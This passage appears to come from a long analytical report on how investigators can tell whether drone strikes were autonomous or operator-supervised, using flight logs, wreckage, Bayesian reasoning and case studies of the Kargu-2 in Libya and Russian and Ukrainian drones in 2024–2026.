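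A logged flight mode doesn't establish the operating mode, because the autopilot could log a dive without recording who selected the target. If the command to dive came from the recognition computer, the examiner would have to find out whether that computer had waited for a person's input. Mantas and Patsakis note that a drone's second computer may store its own traces, such as the scripts it ran and the data it sent to other devices.

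Gaps in a log often have ordinary causes. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* explains that a pilot can pause the continuous sensor entries in flight, while entries for mode changes and events continue. Some logs also omit information an investigator would want. Ascend Engineering's *Taisync Logging to Drone*, a manufacturer's technical note, describes an aircraft that gets its information about the radio link from the ground station, over that same link. When the link fails, the information stops arriving, so the log may not show when the radio disconnected, and the lack of an entry for a lost link would not prove that the link had worked.

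### The operator's station, orders and testimony

The ground station is not destroyed with the munition, and according to Mantas and Patsakis it contains most of the flight data and can be linked to an individual. A station that stored the video, the operator's commands and their times could show that someone approved the target before the munition dived. A missing approval would be weaker evidence that no one did, because the operator may have used another station or deleted the file. The attacking force holds this equipment, so outsiders depend on disclosure, a leak or capture on the battlefield.

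Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article by Gerald Mako, warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny. This is true of the attack itself, but somebody still had to load the area, the hours and the target class before launch, and the computer used for this may have kept those settings. A lack of data is not a sign of autonomy, since Mantas and Patsakis found that simple radio-controlled aircraft, which depend entirely on the pilot, also leave hardly any digital evidence.

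A written order to search a named area for fuel trucks without further approval would be strong evidence of the intended mode, though the crew might have changed the setting in flight. Commanders and headquarters keep such orders and usually classify them.

Operators, commanders and developers can explain what the records leave out, but each may have reasons to mislead. A developer may exaggerate what a product can do, and an operator who fears prosecution may blame the software. Mako's article, for example, concerns a drone developer's claim that Ukrainian drones killed soldiers without human approval in a 2024 test, which Kyiv has not confirmed. Even an honest operator can be wrong about whether the weapon needed her approval, so investigators should ask her what would have happened if she had done nothing, and check her answer against the software.

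### Why dual-mode hardware does not show the mode

If a munition's crew can choose in a menu between "wait for approval" and "attack when found", the munition takes off with the same camera, radio, computer, recognition software and list of target classes either way. Recovering all of these doesn't tell an examiner which mode the crew chose, because the two attacks differ only in the setting, the commands and the state of the link.

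Some Russian weapons appear to have the equipment for both modes. Khomenko, in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, describes one with a Jetson computer and more than 100 gigabytes of visual data. Despite the article's title, the munition also had 3G modems that could have allowed remote control over mobile networks. Litnarovych, in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson in a Shahed alongside a video encoder, which may indicate a live feed. In both cases, analysts inferred from the parts what the weapon could do, but did not show what it had done in an attack.

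A force that pays for an autonomous function probably means to use it, and investigators should account for that when estimating the odds before they examine a particular strike. But it doesn't help them distinguish the strikes in which the crew used the function from the others. Finding a computer that can select targets is informative when investigators didn't know that the model had one, because a munition without the means to select targets could not have selected any. Once they know, finding the same computer in ten more wrecks adds nothing about the mode.

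Hardware can prove an attack was autonomous only if the munition had no receiver, modem or fibre through which an operator could have supervised it, and its software was able to select a target. With a dual-mode munition, investigators have to look for evidence of the mode outside the hardware. The defenders' jamming records might help. If their jammer was blocking the munition's frequencies long before the munition reached the area, an operator probably could not have approved a target there.

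### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. If investigators know only that 100 of 1,000 strikes were autonomous and the other 900 were supervised, the chance that any one of them was autonomous is 10 percent.

Now suppose investigators find no means of communication in the wreckage. They would find none in 95 percent of autonomous attacks, or 95 strikes, and in 10 percent of supervised attacks, or 90 strikes, for instance because fire destroyed the radio or nobody noticed the fibre. Of these 185 strikes, 95 were autonomous, or about 51 percent. Because supervised attacks were so much more common to begin with, a finding that seemed close to conclusive leaves the two modes about equally likely.

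Suppose a further, independent finding appears in 60 percent of autonomous attacks and 20 percent of supervised ones. Counting only the attacks with that finding would leave 57 autonomous and 18 supervised, which raises the chance that the attack was autonomous to 76 percent.

| Finding | If autonomous | If supervised | Chance of autonomous mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
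| No means of communication | 95% | 10% | 51% |
| The same, plus an independent finding | 60% for the new finding | 20% for the new finding | 76% |
| Instead, only an AI computer in a dual-mode weapon | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each finding multiplies them by how many times likelier it is under autonomous use:

(1 ÷ 9) × (95 ÷ 10) × 3 ≈ 3.17, or about 76 percent.

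The last row of the table multiplies the odds by one, so they don't move.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the findings are independent within each mode. Suppose the second finding is radio silence, and an investigator counts it as another factor of 9.5, raising the chance from 51 to 91 percent. Whether that is justified depends on why the first finding might have been misleading. If most of the 90 supervised strikes involved radios that burned on impact, the silence is valuable new evidence, because those radios would have been transmitting in flight. If most involved fibre-optic drones whose cable nobody noticed, the silence adds almost nothing, because those drones would have been silent too.

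Reports can also depend on each other. Meduza and Tom's Hardware both retell the New York Times investigation, so the three articles are not independent confirmations.

The example also assumes that every strike was either autonomous or supervised. If 10 percent were autonomous, 60 percent supervised and 30 percent flights to preset coordinates, and investigators found no means of communication in 95 percent of the preset flights, then finding none would raise the chance of autonomous mode from 10 percent to only about 22 percent. Finding software that could select a target would matter more, since a preset flight doesn't need it.

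The 95 percent figure is also doubtful. It holds only if weapons that attack autonomously rarely have a radio, but a dual-mode munition has one in either mode. If the radio is equally likely to burn in both modes, its absence from the wreckage leaves the chance that the attack was autonomous at 10 percent.

### How to handle and examine the wreckage

All of this assumes that the parts came from the strike in question and that nobody has altered them. A chain of custody, the written record of who had an item, when, and what they did with it, gives others reason to believe both. Accidental mix-ups are a real risk when waves of similar drones hit the same city and volunteers clear the streets within hours.

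Explosives specialists have to make the site safe before anyone handles the munition, and they should record anything they cut or destroy. Investigators should photograph each part where it lies, note the time and coordinates, and seal it in a numbered bag. They should keep recovered electronics off any network through which someone could change the data. Switching on an autopilot can write new entries to its memory, so a laboratory should copy the memory first and work from the copy. It can also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so that other laboratories can check that they have the same copy.

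In Kumar and Kothari's test, the flight log counted time from when the autopilot was powered on, about eight minutes before the log began. To match such a log with a witness's video, an examiner needs a fixed point, such as a satellite time signal or the moment of impact.

Police forces already have procedures for much of this. INTERPOL's *Framework for Responding to a Drone Incident* includes a scene log for the first officers to arrive, an examination log for the laboratory, and criteria for admitting electronic evidence in court. It deals with crimes such as smuggling and flights near airports, and is a template for countries to adapt to their own laws. Mantas and Patsakis found no standardised procedure for drone investigations when they reviewed the field in 2021. They also warned that techniques designed for one commercial model can become obsolete when the manufacturer changes its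 products.

An independent examiner should have no stake in the answer and have access to the original parts, not only photographs. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in the two intact drones from Zaporizhzhia, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. This outside check was useful, but it covered only the computer's identity. The more important claim, that the code revealed which objects the drone would attack, came from Ukrainian officials. A laboratory could test such a claim by running the recovered software on simulated video, with no operator connected, to see whether it commands a dive at a fuel tank. If it does, the weapon could select targets, although the crew may have set it to wait for approval.

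A force that wants to keep the mode unclear can limit what evidence survives, make it unreadable or release only what suits it. None of this proves that the attack was autonomous, since armies also encrypt data and withhold records after supervised strikes because an enemy could learn from them. An army may refuse to release an operator's log, for example, only because it would reveal the range of its radios.

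## The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that a drone chose and attacked people by itself comes from Libya's civil war. In April 2019, forces loyal to the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the internationally recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). Turkey sent the GNA frigates, air defences, drones and military advisers, and by early June 2020 the GNA had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital. One of the Turkish weapons was the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition made by the state-owned company STM. A person can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. It carries a warhead designed either to pierce armour or kill people in the open, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*.

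The claim rests on a short passage in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), UN document S/2021/229. The Panel's six experts monitored the UN arms embargo, among other things, and for that they needed to know whether Kargu-2s had reached Libya and who had sent them. Sending one broke the embargo regardless of whether a person or the weapon later chose its targets.

### What the Panel wrote

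The passage is in paragraph 63, in a section on how smuggled weapons changed the fighting. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced Operation Peace Storm, an offensive. The Panel lists the howitzers, rocket launchers and surveillance drones that supported the offensive, then says that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters.

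In the next sentence, which drew public attention, the Panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. It called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

In paragraph 64, the Panel adds that armed drones and autonomous weapons continually harassed the retreating units. Together they were highly effective against the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar's side. The Panel wrote that the Pantsirs "suffered significant casualties".

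The passage doesn't describe any specific attack by a Kargu-2 with a date, a place and a number of victims. The experts gave such details when they had them. For an attack on homes in Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, they gave the approximate hour, counted 17 dead and 16 injured, and admitted that their images were too poor to identify the weapon.

### Where the information came from

One footnote lists the Panel's sources for the whole section on the fighting: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, the Panel's own analysis, social media commentary and two published papers. *Turning the Tide* (Pack and Pusztai, 2020) covers the military and technological side of the war. The other paper is a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, a research institute.

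The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own. The next sentence, about a Turkish jamming system, cites a "confidential source". So an outsider can't tell whether the programming claim came from an officer who had seen the settings or from an analyst who had read STM's brochure.

The Panel stated that it relied on corroborated evidence and kept to the "highest achievable standard of proof", although the pandemic restricted its travel. Its members visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the offensive. Turkey either did not answer the Panel's enquiries about arms transfers or answered without detail, and the liaison officer for Haftar's army did not reply to its letters.

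Paragraph 63 refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2. The Panel introduced its infographics as the details and evidence of major embargo violations, so annex 30 supports the finding that Turkey sent the weapon. A single page leaves little room for a flight log or a software analysis, and the main text mentions neither. The Panel documented some other violations at length, including that of the *Bana*, a cargo ship that carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli. It published the gaps in the ship's tracking signal to the minute, a fuel delivery note, an account of three crew members' testimony and photographs of a howitzer on board. Paragraph 63 cites no comparable evidence of whether any Kargu-2 was set to supervised or autonomous mode.

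Elsewhere in that paragraph, the experts wrote that Turkey "probably" also used a second type of surveillance drone, but they added no such qualifier to the programming claim. They may have been sure of it, or seen it as background that didn't need a level of confidence.

### What the wording leaves open

"Programmed" could mean that STM had written the software to work this way, which is a capability, or that a crew had chosen the setting before launch, which is a mode. The sentence ends with the word "capability", which favours the first reading, but the experts were describing what had happened in battle, which favours the second.

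The phrase about data connectivity would also fit an attack in which a GNA operator locked on to a truck and the munition then flew to it under terminal guidance, without the data link.

The word "find" is the best support for the view that the munition searched autonomously. "Fire and forget" is an old phrase for weapons that guide themselves to a target somebody has already chosen. By adding "find", the Panel implied that the munition looked for its target after launch. "Remotely engaged" may suggest that an operator controlled the attack from a distance, but it could also mean only that the attackers were far from the people they hit.

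The experts also did not state which weapon attacked which convoy. They wrote "or", so any particular attack in the passage could have come from an armed Bayraktar TB2 drone flown remotely by a crew.

The programming claim is about the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a group, not the Kargu-2 specifically. The Panel's table of arms transfers to the GNA side includes a Harpy, which it identified on 6 April 2020, about seven weeks before its entry for the Kargu-2. A Harpy is designed to attack without a data link, so the claim would be true of the Harpy even if an operator had approved every Kargu-2 strike. This is only a possible explanation, because the Panel doesn't mention the Harpy in paragraph 63. It also wouldn't account for all the damage, because the Panel reported Pantsir losses even when the crews were using cameras instead of radar, and a Harpy needs a radar signal to home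 in on.

The label "lethal autonomous weapons system" does not show which mode was used either, because the Geneva characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of how its crew used it.

### How a possibility became a first

The press began covering the passage at the end of May 2021, almost three months after the date on the report. UNIDIR credits Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, and the journalist David Hambling with reporting it first.

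Some outlets were careful, including Al-Monitor, whose *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) described the incident as the debut of killer robots "if confirmed". The headline of Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* has no hedge, but his opening sentence says only that a drone "may have" done this. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* hedged in the headline but stated as fact that the drone had fired at fleeing forces. Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021) said the UN experts had reported a likely first use against human targets, though the experts had not called anything in the passage a first.

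Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French commentary, begins by stating that, according to the UN, an autonomous drone killed someone on 27 March 2020, the day Serraj announced the offensive. The French wording it quotes from the report may have encouraged a firmer reading. The English original refers to "in effect, a true" capability, while the French describes the weapons as "réellement en mode" (really in the mode) of self-guidance.

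Smaller changes in later accounts also made the evidence look stronger. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge in which James Vincent took the "significant casualties" to be among Haftar's forces in general. In the report, the phrase refers to the Pantsir systems, and the experts attributed the damage to armed drones and autonomous weapons in combination. Live Science wrote that the drones were programmed to attack if they lost contact with an operator, a setting the experts had not described. Even UNIDIR, which was sceptical, wrote of a single strike on a column of retreating troops, although paragraph 63 describes a pattern of attacks.

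Calling the attack a "first" would need separate evidence, since the Harpy had been able to attack without an operator for decades. Kallenborn told Live Science that the concept of autonomous weapons was not new, but that their use of AI might be.

### Testing the claim in four parts

For a Kargu-2 to have attacked people autonomously in Libya, all four statements in this table must be true. The grades describe the public evidence and are not estimates of what happened.

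| Premise | Best public evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2s were in Libya | The Panel's table of transfers and annex 30 | The entry dates from 27 May 2020, so it doesn't place the weapon there in March | Strong |
| They had an autonomous mode | STM's description of the product, and a Turkish official's remark that the capability was feasible | Nobody has published a test of the software used in Libya | Moderate |
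| A crew set that mode | One sentence by the Panel | It has no specific source, and "programmed" is ambiguous | Weak |
| A Kargu-2 struck people in that mode | The Panel's general account of attacks on convoys and retreating fighters | There is no identified attack, and other weapons were in use | Very weak |

The easiest claim to accept is that a Kargu-2 was in Libya. Live Science reported that remnants found there came from one. The 27 May entry records when the experts identified the weapon, which may have arrived earlier. That entry alone can't support the common claim that a Kargu-2 attacked people in March.

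The evidence for an autonomous mode comes mostly from the maker, STM. The Standard's *Robot wars may have started* reported the company's claim that Kargu drones could select targets autonomously, a description it later changed. UNIDIR thought the drones could probably identify moving objects in video and might be able to tell people from cars. It also considered the possibility that they only locked on to objects and tracked them, as a heat-seeking missile does. A product description from 2021 can't show which software was on a munition that flew in 2020.

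The main question is which setting the crew chose. The risk of jamming gave GNA crews a motive to use an autonomous search, but it was as good a reason for an operator to lock on early, so it doesn't help much in telling the two modes apart. It is still the best argument for autonomous use apart from the sentence about programming. The Panel recorded an anti-drone gun among the equipment supplied to Haftar's side in March 2020, and Small Wars Journal described handheld counter-drone systems in the April fighting. Such devices generally jam the radio link.

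Experts who read the passage disagreed about whether anyone had been attacked in this way. Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" it. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". In the article that Rešlová reprints, he also notes that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one system. McDonald's reading is closer to the text. Kallenborn may be right about what the report's writers believed, but readers can't check that belief without knowing its source.

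The lack of an identified victim matters less than it seems to. If crews had repeatedly sent Kargu-2s to search for convoys by themselves, it would be surprising if they had never hit anyone. Some invented numbers show where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure that Kargu-2s were present, 80 percent sure that they could select targets, 30 percent sure that a crew used this mode and 80 percent sure that such use hit somebody. If each figure assumes that the earlier statements are true, the chance of all four is:

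0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent.

Being certain that the weapon was present would raise this estimate only to 19 percent, so more photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage would add almost nothing. If the probability that the crew chose autonomous mode rose from 30 to 70 percent, the estimate would rise to 43 percent.

### What the law would ask

The international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu considered the search for a first robot killing misguided. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) notes that the UN experts neither said for certain that unsupervised weapons had killed anyone nor accused the Kargu-2's users of breaking the laws of war, although they recorded many other violations.

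Nasu argues that a commander can comply with the law without supervising the final attack. If the commander confines the weapon to an area where no civilians are expected, and takes every feasible precaution to keep it that way, the software has much less need to tell civilians from fighters. The harder problem in Libya would have been telling which fighters could lawfully be attacked. The law permits attacks on retreating troops but protects those who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Software might recognise a man throwing down his rifle, but it might not detect that another man still holding one is unconscious. Nasu suggests that a commander who knowingly sends a weapon unable to spare such people may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which violates customary law.

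This argument about what makes an attack lawful is persuasive, but an investigator would still need to know the weapon's mode to decide whom to question about a wounded fighter's death.

### Turkey's denial

Ismail Demir, then Turkey's defence procurement chief, rejected the claim in remarks reported in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He said that in the Turkish system "issuing the final order works very clearly" and that the armed forces' mechanism left no ambiguity. He said the forces never engaged a target they could not identify with 100 percent certainty, and that navigation to the target was also under human control. He conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field".

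Demir based his denial on a rule requiring a final order. In the remarks TurDef reported, he offered no video, operator's log or account of a particular flight. The rule is some evidence that crews sought that order, because soldiers often follow rules, but it can't establish what happened on every flight in a foreign war.

Demir's wording is ambiguous too. A "final order" could mean an operator's approval to strike a particular truck or a commander's permission to launch. A human could control navigation and the munition could still select its own target once it arrived. Demir also spoke about the Turkish Armed Forces, whereas the Panel was describing an offensive by GNA forces with Turkish advisers. Live Science noted that it was unclear whether Turkey had operated the drones or only supplied them. If Libyan crews flew some of them, Demir could have been right about Turkish practice without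 answering the claim.

STM also issued a denial. Shephard Media headlined its report *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but in the article the company denies that the drone attacked targets autonomously in Libya. If the Kargu-2 had an autonomous mode that was not used there, the denial in the article could be true, but the one in the headline would be false.

The denials from Turkey and STM are weak evidence against the claim, because both had reason to reject it whether or not it was true. UNIDIR was similarly skeptical of contractors' boasts about AI, which it judged to be often about as credible as a hostile actor's assurances that a human is always in the loop.

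Neither side has publicly proved its account: the UN experts have not shown that any crew chose the autonomous mode, nor has Turkey shown that an operator approved each target. Turkey is better placed to produce evidence if its forces or advisers kept flight records, though it might not release them even if they supported Demir. The experts may have had a source who saw the weapons being set up but could not safely be named. Their next final report, sent to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 24 May 2022 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2022), is the natural place to look for a correction or further support.

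## Attacks in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about a dozen kilometres from the front line. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The UN experts on Libya never identified a Kargu-2 attack this precisely, but it is still not known who or what was choosing the target in Zaporizhzhia.

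In late August Kramer reported in the New York Times that no pilot had guided the drone. His sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They told him that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, and that once it was close, its software selected the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model that looks about as sophisticated as a hobbyist's aeroplane.

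### Which findings came from the fatal drone

Ukrainian officials presented four main findings from more than one aircraft. The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing similar drones over the city since May.

| Finding | Which drones it covers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| No radio transmissions | The whole group of about six | None reported |
| No antennas for an operator's link | Apparently the fatal drone, and others recovered in the city | Reporters saw two other drones |
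| A Jetson Orin computer | Apparently the fatal drone, and others recovered in the city | Nvidia identified it from photographs of the two other drones |
| Unencrypted terrain images and target classes | At least one module from the 6 July attack, and modules from intact drones | None reported |

The unencrypted data matter most, but it is unclear which aircraft they came from. Kramer mentions "the Nvidia chip in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while Tom's Hardware refers to several "modules recovered from this attack". The group had about six drones, and the computer that investigators read could have come from one that did not explode. The launch crew probably loaded the same software on all of them, but in a series of tests it might have tried different settings on different aircraft. A serial number and a photograph of the module where it lay would show which aircraft it came from.

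The two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita. Meduza reports that even before 6 July, Ukraine had found wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, so the builders had probably left the antennas out.

Everyone who examined the code worked for the Ukrainian side or relied on it for access. Ukraine gains sympathy, and an argument for tighter export controls, if the world believes that Russia lets machines pick targets in a city. Outsiders could check only one of the Ukrainian claims, the identity of the computer, and it turned out to be true. The press accounts quote none of the code and mention no laboratory report. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", but Kramer does not say whether Kushnikov had inspected it himself.

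Rzeczpospolita reported that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings were confirmed. Tom's Hardware and The Insider left out that condition. Neither they nor Meduza included a response from Russia, which would have reason to keep quiet about an experimental weapon however it worked.

### Why the missing radio makes the software more telling

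Missing antennas and radio silence would also fit a drone on a fibre-optic cable or one flying to preset coordinates. Investigators who had intact drones would have noticed a cable spool, and none of the accounts mentions one. A preset flight is harder to rule out, because petrol stations do not move and a simple one-way attack drone can reach one from its coordinates. The stored terrain images do not rule it out either, since a drone on a preset flight could use them to navigate when jammers block satellite navigation.

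The remaining evidence for target selection is therefore the list of target classes that Ukrainian officials say they found in the code. In a weapon with a working radio, such a list would prove little, because the software might only suggest targets to an operator, but this drone apparently had no way to do that. Software that recognises propane tanks on such a weapon has few plausible uses except to steer the weapon into one. The software might have been gathering data for the tests, but any data stored on the drone would probably be destroyed when it exploded.

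The pattern of attacks also offers some support. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the autonomous drones had been aiming at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, though drones flying to accurate coordinates could produce the same pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, so they evidently believe their own account. The sheeting could also serve as a test. A drone flying to coordinates would hit a covered tank as often as a bare one, and a human pilot would probably see through the disguise. If the drones missed covered tanks far more often, that would be good evidence that software was finding the targets. The city would need to record which tanks it had covered and when, and exclude misses caused by the netting or air defences.

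### Does "fully autonomous" fit?

According to the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station and the kinds of object to attack, and left the software to choose among the objects there. That is an autonomous mode, provided the software had more than one such object to choose from.

The software may not have had much to choose between. Propane tanks stand still, and a planner could have counted them on a satellite picture. If the station had only one tank, an instruction to hit a tank there would have specified the target, and the software only had to find it. This would be terminal guidance without a radio. If the station had several tanks, perhaps including one on a delivery lorry, the software had to select one. The accounts do not describe the layout, but a visitor to the station could count the tanks.

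The CCW characterisation makes an exception for a specific group of targets that people have determined themselves. A Russian official might claim that this exception applies because planners had determined the tanks at this station. The argument would probably fail, because the chair's reading depends on what a system can do, and software that recognises propane tanks in general could also attack them at a station that nobody had studied.

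"Fully" understates how much people decided. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reported that operators sent the drone towards the "general vicinity" of the station, whereas Kramer's sources said the operators had programmed it to go to that particular station. They would have left far more to the software if they had sent the drone to search a whole neighbourhood for tanks.

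The drone crashed before reaching the station, and it may have hit the wall before its software had selected a target. Kramer's sources said the target was "most likely" propane tanks, which suggests that they inferred it from the list of classes and had no log of an actual selection. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* says more cautiously that the AI was supposed to select the target as the drone approached. If the drone crashed before that selection, the crew had launched it in an autonomous mode but it had not yet selected a target.

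This detail disappeared as the story spread. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". People had selected the station, and the drone did not strike it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Taken literally, that can't be right, because Russia had for years used drones that fly to preset coordinates, which also have no human in the loop after launch. Bondar's narrower claim concerned civilian deaths from a Russian drone built to select its own target.

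The three people died because the drone could not get around a building. A drone flying to preset coordinates might have hit the same building, but a pilot watching the video might have avoided it or seen the people below. So the lack of supervision may have contributed to the deaths even if the software's choice of target did not. An inquiry into the strike should start with the people who planned a route past an apartment building and chose a city petrol station for a weapons test. Kramer reports that it is unclear why Russia picked such targets.

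It is also doubtful that this Molniya was a loitering munition. Tom's Hardware uses the term for another Russian drone, the V2U, but not for the Molniya. The accounts describe a drone that flew to one site and looked for an object on its approach, and they do not mention it waiting over the area. If it could circle and try again when it saw no tank, it would qualify. Otherwise it was a one-way attack drone that picked its own aim point. The classification does not affect which mode was used. More importantly, this version seems to have had no supervised mode, so its crew could not have kept an operator in control during the flight and could only decide what to load before launch.

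### The V2U and the MS001

Russia had already tried self-targeting on the V2U, which has been in combat since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart that June and found a Jetson Orin mounted on a Chinese circuit board. According to International Business Times, the aircraft also contained an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor and a Swiss microcontroller. The agency thought the V2U navigated by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the ground, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable.

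The wireless adapter seems to conflict with the Ukrainian finding that the V2U had no communication parts for an operator to use. Such adapters usually provide short-range Wi-Fi, so the crew may have used it only to load maps before launch. It might also have let several V2Us exchange data in flight.

Ukrainian accounts also differ on what the computer was for. According to International Business Times, the intelligence agency believes the computer enables autonomous flight and target selection. An analyst cited by UNITED24 Media describes its use in the V2U more narrowly, as "terminal targeting". In a drone with no link to an operator, that could mean homing in on an object whose picture or position the crew had loaded beforehand, in which case a person would have chosen the target before launch.

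By August 2026 the V2U had been in combat for eighteen months, but the reports do not identify any particular strike in which it selected its own target. The phrase "in combat use" covers every flight, including any in which the crew loaded a fixed aim point.

Claims of autonomy are stronger for the MS001, an upgraded Shahed. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes the Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov, who calls the drone a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". He says it uses thermal vision and can identify targets without coordinates. Its Jetson computer can perform 67 trillion operations per second, but that doesn't show whether a person approves its targets.

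Ukrainian air defences intercepted an MS001 in the Sumy region, in the north-east of the country, before it struck anything, so its wreckage cannot show how it would have ended its attack. Its software could show what the designers intended, but the reports of Klochkov's claim mostly describe the hardware. Particle's *Russia Fields Autonomous MS001 Drone Swarms Powered by Nvidia AI Chips*, a news aggregator's summary, lists a radio modem among the parts. If the list is correct, the modem may have let an operator supervise the MS001, or it may have connected several drones to each other. Klochkov's phrase "without external commands" would then describe something the drone could do, though the crew might still have sent it commands.

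The video encoder in another upgraded Shahed is just as ambiguous. UNITED24 Media took it as a sign that the drone might send live video to an operator, but the encoder may only have sent digital images to the Jetson. The wiring would show whether the encoder was connected to a transmitter.

According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence reported on 12 August 2026 that a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained the same computer, with markings that dated it to March 2025. This is evidence about Russia's supply of chips, but it doesn't show who picks the missile's target.

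### When a person picks the target and software finishes the attack

Most drones that carry such computers seem to leave the choice of target to a person. Meduza reports that until now both armies had used machine vision at scale only in the final stage, after an operator had picked the target. If investigators find a Jetson in a wreck and know nothing else about the drone model, it therefore probably used a lock-on system.

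Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine*, a summary of another New York Times report, shows how easily readers can confuse supervised and autonomous modes. It describes drones at the front capable of "independently targeting and attacking a target" without human intervention at the final stage. "Targeting" could mean choosing a truck or steering towards one, and only the words "at the final stage" suggest that a person may have been involved earlier.

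That final stage has become longer. CSIS found that the range of Ukrainian recognition software had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two in 72. If the link fails just after lock-on, people near the target may see the drone arrive more than a minute after anyone last controlled it.

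Even then, a person had looked at and chosen the particular target before lock-on. In Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, planners chose a petrol station before launch, and nobody looked at the tank or the people near it during the attack.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Most of the physical evidence from Ukraine comes from Russian weapons that Ukrainians have recovered. The public evidence for Ukraine's own autonomous attacks is testimony. One account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Matthew Sparkes reported it in New Scientist in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which retells Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024, and he said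 there was "no connection to the drone at all."

RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, reports that the quadcopters had to cover three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. On arrival, they switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a set area and attacked any enemy object they found. According to this account, the army did not repeat the experiment or adopt the technology for wider use.

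If the description is accurate, the quadcopters were used in autonomous mode, because they searched an area and chose what to hit, with no link during the attack through which anyone could approve or stop it. Small Wars Journal describes the drones as cutting their link, which implies they had one at the start, but a crew that watched only the outward flight could not have approved a target found afterwards. The quadcopters also fit the definition of a loitering munition better than the Molniya does.

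Whether the drones killed anyone is less certain. They sent no video, so nobody has a recording of the attack. Piloted drones flew over later, and the Ukrainians concluded from what they saw that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". RBC-Ukraine calls this conclusion unambiguous. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, based on the same Ars Technica report, introduces the story more cautiously with "if this is true".

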